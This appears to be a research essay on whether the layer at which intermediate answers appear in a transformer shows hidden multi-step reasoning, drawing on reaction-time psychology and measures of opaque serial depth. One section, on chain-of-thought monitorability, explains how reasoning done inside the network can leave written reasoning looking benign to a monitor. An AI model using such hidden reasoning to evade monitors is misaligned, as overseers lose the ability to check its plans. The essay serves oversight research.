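# Inferring Hidden Serial Reasoning from the Layer at Which Answers Appear

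## Why the depth of an answer might reveal hidden reasoning

Large language models can answer some questions that take several steps without writing any of the steps down. Given the words "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model may produce the right name at once, though most people would first have to recall who sang the song. One explanation is hidden serial reasoning, in which the network computes an intermediate result (here, the singer) and uses it for the next step without writing out either one. The network processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers, so researchers look for hidden reasoning by recording the layer at which each name first becomes readable in the network's internal state. If the singer's name appears before the mother's, some take this as a sign that the model worked through the question step by step. Whether they are right depends on how a language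 model computes and on what else could put the two names in that order.

### How a model gets from text to the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or smaller pieces of words, and learn to predict which token is most likely to come next (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). To write an answer, a model predicts one token, appends it to the text and predicts again. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

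The model keeps one running vector at each token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

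Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and brings in a weighted mix of what their vectors hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Write h(l) for the residual stream at one position after l layers. The next layer turns it into

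h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell the rule out in two moves, because the MLP works on a vector that attention has already updated:

m = h(l) + attention(h(l) at this position and all earlier ones)

h(l+1) = m + MLP(m)

(Both versions omit a rescaling step that doesn't affect the argument.) After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one next token.

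### Why layers put computation in order

Starting from the input, each layer computes the vector at a position from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. So nothing computed at a layer can depend on a higher layer or a later token. The underlying fact, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition, is that only the residual stream carries information between the network's components across layers and positions.

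The prompt about "Superstition" comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). It combines two facts, that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder and that his mother is Lula. Each fact is a hop, or one step in a chain. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops. In function notation, the answer is mother(singer(Superstition)), which we would ordinarily evaluate from the inside out.

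A transformer processes all the words of a prompt in parallel, so its computation does not follow the order of the words. But a word's position still limits what its vectors can contain. The vectors at "mother" and "singer" cannot contain information about the song at any layer, because the title comes after them. The last token of the title is the earliest position where a model could work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder. "Lula" has to be available at "is", because the vector there determines the next token.

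Suppose a 32-layer model writes "Stevie Wonder" into the residual stream at the title in layer 10. Attention in layer 11 is then the first component that can carry the name over to "is", and the MLP in layer 11 is the first that can turn it into "Lula". If the name appeared only at the end of layer 32, nothing in that forward pass could use it. A model that needs "Stevie Wonder" to reach "Lula" must therefore produce "Stevie Wonder" in a lower layer, or at the latest in the attention half of the same layer. An ordinary transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question, so that number doesn't show how many steps the computation took. The layer at which a result appears is the closest measure the network offers of when the result was computed.

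A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it first writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder", the name is among the input tokens for its next forward pass, where even the lowest layer can use it, and only one hop remains. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this is the only way for information in a transformer to get from later layers back to earlier ones, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point.

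This also matters outside the study of network internals, because reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to oversee it. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Korbak and colleagues argue that such a monitor works best when a task is too hard to do without writing; if the harmful part of the reasoning fits inside the network, the text can look benign. The share of reasoning that fits inside the network seems to be growing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain changes of architecture. They expect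 written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models scale. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) describes how one such architectural change alarmed safety researchers in September 2026, after a news report that OpenAI's Astra model sends its hidden vectors through the same layers repeatedly. This would let it do more computation before it has to write. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. With a dependable test for hidden steps, overseers would know how much the text leaves out.

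### The inference and its four premises

A readout is any method that turns a middle-layer vector into a guess about what it encodes. At some layer a readout recovers "Stevie Wonder", and at a higher layer it recovers "Lula". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon. They call it natural to locate the two steps by finding the first point in the network where each one's output appears. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, call the view behind this approach the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis, and they dispute it. The hypothesis is that one group of layers computes the first bridge entity, a later group takes that entity as input and computes the next, and so on up to the answer.

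To get from the observation to the conclusion that the model reasoned in steps, one needs four premises:

1. A step that uses an earlier result needs later layers than the step that produced it.
2. A result becomes decodable at the layer where the model computes it.
3. The model computes the final answer from the intermediate result.
4. No other route to the answer explains the same pattern.

Only the premise about later layers comes from the architecture. If a model goes from song to singer to mother, the singer must come before the mother. But the architecture does not guarantee the converse, that if the singer comes first, the model went from song to singer to mother. The order is still some evidence, because it could have been different. Liu and colleagues stress that hop-aligned circuits require a bridge entity to become decodable before the answers that depend on it, so a reversed order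 would be evidence against such circuits.

It would count against them if decodability kept pace with computation, but a readout can miss a result that the model has already computed. A vector with thousands of entries has room to hold the result in a form that a given readout doesn't detect. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors for input and output tokens mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass other information to one another. Biran and colleagues found such a case in early layers, where the model's own output step did not place the bridge entity among the top candidates but a different readout recovered it. A delay of the same number of layers for both names would not change their order, but a delay for only the singer could reverse it.

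An intermediate result can also be present in a network without being used. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) builds on earlier work finding that early MLP layers look up many known facts about a subject at once and store them at the subject's last token. If something similar happens at "Superstition", the singer's name becomes readable there whether or not any later layer uses it. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, discuss the same worry using a question about the first letter of the colour of a banana. A network might activate "yellow" and later "y" independently, because both are attributes of bananas. They think independence becomes harder to maintain when a whole ranking carries over, with "yellow", "brown" and "green" active in the middle layers and "y", "b" and "g" following in the same order. They found such matching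 rankings, which makes coincidence less likely, but a common cause could still produce the match. Testing whether the network uses the intermediate result requires altering that result inside the network and checking whether the answer changes too.

### Other routes to the right answer

The last premise, that nothing else explains the pattern, is the hardest to establish, because the model could arrive at "Lula" in at least three other ways.

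One is that the model recalls the composed fact directly. It might hold "mother of the singer of" as a single relation that leads from the song straight to Lula, a possibility that Biran and colleagues raise themselves. A model can learn such a link from its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and her name may occur so often near "United States" that a model can answer without using her birth year, 1984, or the Olympics. The paper calls this a subject-object shortcut.

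*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports signs of such direct routes in a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model went from an English word to the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite was clearly readable along the way. When it went from a film to the birth year of the film's director, and got the year right, no trace of the director appeared. The readout could have missed the director, but a second method gave similar results. Direct recall alone predicts that the bridge entity never appears, which differs from the pattern at issue. It becomes a rival explanation for that pattern if the singer's name appears anyway, as a by-product of looking up facts about the song.

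Several associations can also add up in parallel. Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, raised the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others raised the scores of countries in general, such as Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the subject. Italy scored highest when the model summed these contributions, so neither group needed to determine the answer alone.

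Extending the finding to the song is speculative, because those were one-hop facts. Roughly, "mother" would raise the scores of women's names, "Superstition" would raise the scores of names connected with the song, and Lula would gain from both. These contributions can be computed in parallel. Yet the singer's name, as the one most closely tied to the song, could easily become readable before Lula had the highest total, and the answers would then appear across the layers in the same order as in a two-step process.

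Shalev and colleagues propose a different kind of parallelism, in which the network represents several candidate bridge entities at once and the second hop operates on all of them. This is still serial reasoning, but there is no single intermediate answer for a readout to find.

Finally, a model can guess by picking a common answer. "United States" often follows "the country of", whoever the sentence is about. Yang, Kassner and colleagues call this a relation-object shortcut. It matters more for questions about countries, which have a short list of likely answers, than for a question whose answer is "Lula", which few models would guess.

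Researchers try to screen out these routes before analyzing layers. Biran and colleagues dropped a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is", which omits the song, or after "The spouse of Imagine is", which omits the relation. Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first and last entities never appeared together in any of them. They judged 85% of the questions in an earlier test set to be prone to shortcuts. Screening still leaves gaps, because a model that fails on "The spouse of Imagine is" could have stored the answer to the full phrase.

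Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several pathways at once, from shallow matching of words that occur together to multi-hop reasoning, and they looked for the two-hop pathway even where it was not the main influence on the output. When "Stevie Wonder" appears at a lower layer than "Lula", the model may therefore have performed a genuine two-step computation that contributed only a little to the answer.

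## How psychologists infer mental stages from response times

Psychologists have tried to infer hidden mental steps from timing since the nineteenth century. They could not watch a person recall a singer and then the singer's mother, but they could measure how long the answer took. If every step takes time, comparing response times across tasks should reveal which steps a person went through. The inference from layers is similar but uses depth instead of time, and psychologists encountered many of its problems first.

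### Donders' subtraction method

The draft textbook chapter *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004) recounts that people once believed thought was instantaneous. Hermann von Helmholtz undermined that belief in 1850 by showing that nerve impulses travel at only about 30 metres per second. He stimulated a nerve at different distances from the muscle and subtracted one delay from the other. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied subtraction to mental operations in *The speed of mental processes*.

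Donders used three tasks. In one version, people heard a syllable and repeated it as fast as they could:

- In the a task, they knew in advance which syllable was coming.
- In the b task, any of five syllables could come, and they repeated whichever they heard.
- In the c task, any of the five could come, but they repeated only one of them and otherwise stayed silent.

The a task requires a person only to detect the sound and respond. The c task also requires identifying the syllable, and the b task requires both identifying the syllable and choosing among responses. According to Hanover College's *Reaction Time*, c minus a gives the time for identification, and b minus c gives the time for selection. Donders calculated 47 milliseconds for identification and 36 for selection.

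Donders' interpretation of these figures is correct only if a stage can be added without changing the others, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. It may not hold even in Donders' tasks. A person who knows which syllable is coming can prepare to say it, so the response may be faster in the a task. Someone doing the c task still has to decide whether to speak, which is arguably a choice between responses. If so, the estimate for identification includes some selection time. According to Sanders, in *Reaction Processes*, psychologists realised in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders' hypothesis by experiment.

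### Sternberg's additive factors

One way round the problem is to keep the task the same and vary only how much work it takes. Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Laboratories, did this in the 1960s by asking people to memorise a short list of digits, then showing them a single digit and asking whether it was on the list. The average response time was roughly 400 + 38n milliseconds for a list of n digits, so each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds. We would expect this constant increase if people compared the test digit with each remembered digit in turn.

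Each extra item on the list added about the same amount of time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would search only about half the list, on average, before answering "yes", and each extra item would add half as much time as on "no" trials. Sternberg concluded that people scan the whole list even after finding the digit.

Sternberg turned this approach into a general method in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The additive-factor method looks for experimental manipulations, or factors, whose effects on the average response time do not interact. Suppose someone takes 400 milliseconds to judge a clearly printed digit against a short list. Blurring the digit adds 50 milliseconds and lengthening the list adds 80. If blurring slows only the stage that identifies the digit, and the longer list slows only the stage that searches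 memory, doing both should add 130:

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 ms | 480 ms |
| Blurred digit | 450 ms | 530 ms |

The interaction is whatever remains after adding the separate effects:

interaction = time with both − time with blur − time with long list + time with neither

Here the interaction is 530 − 450 − 480 + 400 = 0 milliseconds. But suppose people carry the blurred image into the memory search, where it slows every comparison. A longer list then adds more time when the digit is blurred, so the response time with both a blurred digit and a longer list might be 570 milliseconds instead of 530, an interaction of 40 milliseconds. Sternberg would take that as a sign that the two factors affect at least one stage in common.

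Sternberg argues in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013) that an interaction of zero supports, but does not prove, the joint hypothesis that the processes run one after another and that each factor influences only one of them (selective influence). Critics had objected that the method needs separate evidence for selective influence before it can be used. Sternberg replies that the two parts of the hypothesis together predict an interaction of zero, so confirming that prediction supports both, as with any other theory.

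In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, while the word may name a different colour. Paler ink slowed people down, as did a conflicting word, and the two delays added together when both were present. Sternberg's explanation is that people first discriminate the colour and then retrieve its name. But this account also has a parallel component, because people must recognise the word too, perhaps while they are still discriminating the colour.

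### Other processes that give the same times

Processes that overlap in time can also produce 530 milliseconds. In James McClelland's 1979 cascade model, each process continuously passes partial results to the next, which starts working before the first has finished. The person responds once activity in the last process reaches a threshold. Slowing any one process delays the build-up of activity in the last, and slowing two can cause a delay close to the sum of their separate delays. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, count this among the ambiguities that behavioural methods cannot fully resolve.

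Psychologists have responded by looking at more than the average response time. In 1993, Roberts and Sternberg compared stage models with a version of the cascade model and with an "alternate pathways" model, in which a person takes one route on some trials and a different route on others. They assumed that the durations of successive stages vary independently, which let them predict the spread of response times as well as the average. Sternberg reports that they could use these predictions to tell the models apart on five sets of data.

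In the alternate-pathways model, each trial uses only one of two processes, but the average response time can still change as it would with two serial stages. Suppose people take route A on half the trials and route B on the other half, and both routes normally take 400 milliseconds. One manipulation slows route A by 100 milliseconds, which raises the average by 50. Another slows route B by 160, which raises it by 80. With both manipulations, half the trials take 500 milliseconds and half take 560, so the average is 530, the same as with two stages. The standard deviation distinguishes the two models. It is 50 milliseconds with the first manipulation, 80 with the second and 30 with both, whereas independent stages would have raised it to about 94 with both. An average over many questions put to a language model could come from a similar mixture, with two-hop reasoning on some questions and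 direct recall on others.

James Townsend raised a different difficulty by proving that parallel models can mimic serial ones. In the memory-scanning task, for example, a person could compare the test digit with every item on the list at once, but have a fixed capacity to share among the comparisons. One comparison alone would take 38 milliseconds. Two would each run at half speed and finish together after 76 milliseconds, and three would finish after 114. Each additional item would therefore add 38 milliseconds, just as it would if the person compared the items one at a time.

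Townsend held that serial and parallel processing "can and should be distinguished", as the title of his 1990 article puts it. One approach is to slow separate processes and see how the effects combine. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, used a project-scheduling technique to extend Sternberg's method to tasks in which some processes run at the same time. In such tasks, prolonging two processes generally produces an interaction of a simple form. If identification and memory search started together and took equally long, and the response had to wait for both to finish, the manipulations in the table would give response times of 450 and 480 milliseconds separately but only 480 together. Capacity sharing complicates even this test, because a slowed process may draw capacity away from the other.

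People can also trade accuracy for speed. If a longer list makes them more cautious, they will take longer without performing any extra step. Experimenters therefore compare error rates as well as times. When people are both slower and less accurate in a condition, caution alone is unlikely to explain the delay.

A more ambitious approach is to model the decision itself. *Putting neurons in culture* (Dehaene, 2006), a lecture at the Collège de France, describes a model in which the brain accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes responses slower but more reliable. Suppose people judge whether a number is larger or smaller than a reference. Under this model, writing the number as a word, or requiring two taps instead of one, should add a fixed delay. Bringing the number closer to the reference slows the accumulation of evidence, so response times should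 become both longer and more variable.

None of these replies justifies inferring serial stages from additive times alone. But Sternberg points out that every rival model known to produce additive effects still contains distinct processes that respond to different factors. Stafford and Gurney proposed a single-process model as a counterexample in 2011, but its effects were not additive in its own simulation. The extra time for a conflicting word should have stayed constant as the colour became more saturated, but it fell from 1.77 units to 1.00 and then rose to 1.47. So additive effects are good evidence that a task involves separable processes, but weaker evidence that one finishes before the next starts.

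### What people do when they chain two operations

Most of this work concerned steps such as perceiving and responding. An experiment in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) is closer to asking a language model a two-hop question. People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five. The judgement depends on the result of the arithmetic, just as finding a singer's mother depends on knowing who the singer is.

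Across four experiments, people worked approximately in sequence. But they seemed to start the comparison before they had finished the addition, and at first they wrongly compared the digit on the screen. Someone who sees 4 and has to add 2 should answer "larger", because 6 is more than 5. At first, though, the person compares 4 with 5, which favours "smaller". If a readout of that person's brain recovered "smaller" before "6", the answer would seem to have come before the intermediate result. That would be true of the first, mistaken comparison, but the person would still go on to use the 6.

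Sackur and Dehaene also showed people digits they could not consciously see and made them guess the answer. People could carry out each operation on its own this way, but they could not chain the two. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people perform two fast tasks in succession on visible stimuli, either independently or with the second depending on the first. Chaining added time beyond the usual delay from doing two tasks in a row, and it made response times more variable. The added time is a direct problem for pure insertion, since a chain takes longer than its parts combined.

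Some experiments find traces of the intermediate result itself. After adding three numbers, people have trouble telling the sum of the first two from the numbers they were given, according to *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, so the intermediate sum evidently stays active after the calculation ends. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) followed the calculation as it happened by asking adults to point to the answers of single-digit sums on a number line. People first moved their finger towards the larger number, then veered slowly towards the answer by an amount proportional to the smaller number. The movement suggests that they handled the two numbers one after the other, though there was no sharp boundary between the stages.

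### Reading the steps from brain activity

Brain recordings are more like layer-by-layer analysis than response times are, because they reveal something about what the brain represents at each moment. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields the brain produces. King and Dehaene describe how to train a separate classifier on each time slice of such a recording. For example, one classifier might learn to tell whether a person saw a picture on the left or the right from the signal at 100 milliseconds, and another from the signal at 110 milliseconds. Plotting the classifiers' accuracy over time shows when the information becomes decodable. In a simple response task, the method recovered first the location of the stimulus, then the response it called for, then the response the person made, and finally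 whether the brain had registered an error.

A sequence like this resembles the singer's name appearing before the mother's, and it also leaves open whether the brain uses the information a classifier can find. In *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, classifiers could tell from MEG whether a person was looking at something animate from 60 milliseconds after it appeared. People asked to make that judgement took 469 milliseconds on average. The information also became decodable at 60 milliseconds when people were doing a different, distracting task, so its first appearance did not depend on whether they needed it for their task. The decoded representations did, however, help predict response times.

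An accuracy curve also doesn't distinguish one lasting process from a chain of short ones. King and Dehaene address this by training each classifier at one time and testing it at others, which they call temporal generalisation. If a classifier trained at 150 milliseconds still works at 350, the brain is probably keeping the information in the same form. If every classifier works only briefly, the form keeps changing. In one of their examples, people heard four identical sounds followed by either the same sound or a different one. Classifiers could decode the difference from about 100 to 400 milliseconds, but each worked for only part of that time, so the brain went through a series of distinct patterns. This is better evidence for a sequence than the curve alone, though it still doesn't show that one pattern caused the next.

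The moment at which decoding starts also depends on the strength of the signal, so it is an imperfect measure of when the signal begins. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, simulated three sets of data that differed only in signal strength. In each set, the signal began at 50 milliseconds and peaked at 100. After they added noise, the strong signal became statistically significant first, and the weak one much later.

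The reason is simple arithmetic. FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?*, a page of help for users of a brain-recording toolbox, illustrates it with the t-statistic:

t = √N × (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation)

If the standard deviation is 10 and the threshold is t = 2, then N = 100 measurements can detect a difference of 2, and N = 400 can detect a difference of 1. A growing signal reaches 1 before it reaches 2, so collecting more data makes the apparent onset earlier even though the brain's activity hasn't changed. Other analysis choices can even make the onset appear before the signal starts. When Grootswagers and colleagues smoothed a simulated signal that started at 50 milliseconds, a common kind of filter made it detectable 40 milliseconds too early.

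A partial remedy from earlier work is to use less data for the condition that is easier to decode, so that both conditions reach the same peak before their onsets are compared. The same concern applies to names in a language model. "Stevie Wonder" is a much more familiar name than "Lula" and may well leave a stronger trace. A readout could then recover it at a lower layer even if the network began working on both names at once.

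### From response times to layers

The next table restates the assumptions behind the human studies as assumptions about layers. A decoding onset corresponds to the layer of emergence, which is the first layer at which a readout recovers an answer by some stated criterion.

| Assumption about people | Counterpart for layers | How the counterpart can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged | Adding a hop to a question leaves the model's work on the other hops unchanged | The extra words can change the computation from the lowest layers up |
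| Each manipulation affects only one step | Making one hop harder delays only that hop | A more obscure song can make both the singer and the singer's mother harder to recall |
| One step finishes before the next begins | The model settles on the bridge entity before the second hop starts | The second hop can start from a partial result or from several candidates |
| A constant cost per item means that people handle items in turn | A constant number of extra layers per hop means that the model handles hops in turn | Parallel contributions can also take several layers to build up |
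| People are equally careful in every condition | The readout's criterion is equally strict for every answer | A stricter criterion makes the same answer emerge later |
| Decoding begins when the brain begins to represent something | An answer's layer of emergence is the layer that computes it | A strong signal crosses the threshold before a weak one |

The analogy has limits, some of which give researchers who study networks an advantage. Psychologists have to infer which stages exist and in what order they occur, whereas the order of a network's layers is part of its design. Sternberg warns against confusing a stage, a process that occupies a stretch of time, with a processor, a part that does the work. People can use one processor in two stages, as when a reader revises a first impression of a letter after seeing the letters around it. An ordinary transformer uses each layer once per forward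 pass, so a layer's place in the stack fixes its place in the sequence. But layers are still processors and need not match stages one to one, because two independent steps can share a layer and a single hop can take several layers.

Sternberg also notes that a stage need not use the output of the stage before it. Someone searching a crowded display may compare the target with one item after another without using the result of the previous comparison. Similarly, although a model's layers run in a fixed order, a computation in a later layer may not use the result of one in an earlier layer.

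The network is harder to study than a person in one respect. Anyone with a clock can record a person's response time, which gets longer when the task gets harder. A forward pass has the same depth for every question, so it has no direct equivalent of a person taking 400 milliseconds on one question and 530 on another. Researchers have to choose a readout and a criterion to determine the layer at which an answer settled, even in studies that then correlate that layer with human response times. The measurement therefore includes the readout's errors.

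Researchers can, however, alter a network's internal states exactly. A psychologist who blurs a digit has to assume that the blur affects only perception, and has to average over many trials because people's responses vary. A researcher studying a network can rerun the same prompt, keep everything up to a chosen layer the same, and replace a single vector there. In Sackur and Dehaene's task, the equivalent would be to change a person's mental representation of 6 to 4 halfway through a trial and see whether their answer changed from "larger" to "smaller".

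## How many dependent steps fit into one forward pass

A forward pass uses the same layers for every question, and no layer can use a result from a later layer in the same pass. This limits how many dependent steps, or hops, a model can perform before it has to write something down. If each hop took one layer, a 32-layer model could follow a chain of at most 32 hops. But the layer count is a poor guide to how many hops a model can follow, and to which intermediate answers a readout should find on the way.

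Dependent steps are hard to count partly because "layer" has no fixed meaning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether the rescaling steps inside a transformer are separate layers, and whether attention should count as deeper than a single matrix multiplication. They count basic operations instead of layers, using an idea from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

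### Opaque serial depth

In complexity theory, a circuit breaks a computation into simple operations called gates. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, a gate either combines two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them, or taking the larger or smaller) or applies a function made of smooth pieces to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth counts only the operations that must run one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the numbers can be added in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, then the last two together. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

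Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies a simple function to the result (1), which makes 2.
- Each neuron in the second multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the products (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4.
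- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the paper defines a network's depth by the shallowest of them:

depth of a network = the smallest value, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit

"Reasonable size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this condition, a giant table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any network. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible for a real model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of the circuit implied by the network's design, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

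Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between points that a person could read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. For a transformer, the deepest stretch is therefore a single forward pass at the longest context the model accepts. Written reasoning doesn't increase opaque serial depth beyond its effect on context length, because the count restarts at each token.

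Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole context of T tokens, and each has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end adds 48. The bound is therefore

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

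which comes to 4,490 at the longest context, about 32,000 tokens. Doubling the context adds only 8.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

A depth of 4,490 corresponds to fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning, because looking up a single fact takes many operations. Each layer contributes about 170 to 190 operations, most of which go into adding up long lists of numbers. A model also may not use all of its depth. Within one model family, the bound is almost proportional to the number of layers, so the measure is more useful for comparing different designs.

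Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the bound on opaque depth automatically, with results about 28% higher than their hand calculations. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less opaque depth. But much of the gap arises because their example has 28 layers and Gemma has 48. Per layer, the figures are about 146 and 235.

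The bound changes more when a model can carry hidden vectors forward without turning them into text. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some experimental models reason by feeding their final hidden vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. If nobody can read those vectors, a hundred such steps multiply the depth by a hundred. If a model can store hidden vectors in a lasting memory, process them again later and store the results, its layers, width and context length no longer bound its depth.

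These figures depend on which points someone calls readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice takes judgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposes a more specific rule for AI companies. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text, code or other material that people understand, if virtually every token the model can choose from got its meaning that way, and if nobody has since altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. A company can apply the rule before it trains anything. However, written reasoning still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish, so the measure concerns what an architecture permits and can miss a real loss of legibility.

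For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ of the vector width + log₂ of the context length + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

By Redwood's count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of about 2,000, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. Redwood lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it needs fewer gates for the same work. Depths are therefore comparable only when calculated the same way. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's count. Redwood thinks the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro reflects a flaw in the definition, because the extra depth comes from long series of operations that do very little computation.

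### Eight hops in three rounds

Depth limits how many operations a model can run one after another, but following a chain of eight hops doesn't take eight sequential steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) show why in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, which studies tasks where a model has to follow a chain of links through a text.

Suppose a prompt lists who reports to whom in a company and asks who is eight levels above e0. Person e0 reports to e1, e1 reports to e2, and so on up to e8. A transformer works on all positions in parallel, so it can trace every person's chain of bosses at once instead of climbing one level at a time from e0. At the start, the vector at each person's position holds the name of that person's boss. In each round, every position looks up the person it currently names and copies the name stored at that person's position.

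| | Position of e0 | Position of e2 | Position of e4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | e1 | e3 | e5 |
| After round 1 | e2 | e4 | e6 |
| After round 2 | e4 | e6 | e8 |
| After round 3 | e8 | (past the top) | (past the top) |

In round 1, the position of e0 names e1, looks there and finds e2. In round 2 it looks at e2's position, which by now holds e4. In round 3 it looks at e4's position and finds e8. Each round doubles the distance covered, so ten rounds would be enough for a chain of 1,024. (Attention only looks backwards, so the prompt has to list the top of the company first.)

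Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can follow k links in their version of the task, so five layers are enough for eight links. They also show that, if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds, a transformer of moderate width needs at least on the order of log k layers, so no such model can do much better than doubling.

The position of e0 holds e1, e2, e4 and finally e8, but never e3, e5, e6 or e7, even though the answer depends on all eight links. A researcher who read only that position and expected one hop per layer would find half the chain missing and might conclude that the model had taken a shortcut. Reading every position would reveal the missing names, but they would not appear in chain order, because e8 is present at e7's position from the start, before e2 or e4 has reached the position of e0. So a model can carry out a multi-step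 computation without showing every intermediate answer where a researcher looks for it, and without using a separate layer for each hop.

It is less clear whether doubling applies to a question like the one about "Superstition". Doubling works because each link has its own position in the prompt, but the prompt about the song has no position for Stevie Wonder. To answer a longer question about the employer of the singer's mother, a model could in principle combine "employer of the mother of" into one relation while it was still looking up the singer. But it would need a combined relation that worked for any singer, which seems to require a lot of capacity. Doubling also offers little benefit when there are only two hops. It is more plausible for long chains of facts given in the prompt than for facts recalled from training.

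### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Some chains are too long for a model with a fixed number of layers, however efficient its method. Complexity theorists study this limit by asking which problems a transformer can solve for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming it stores numbers with realistic precision. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when each gate can take a majority vote among any number of inputs. Such circuits can multiply and sort long lists of numbers, but most theorists believe that they cannot track the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

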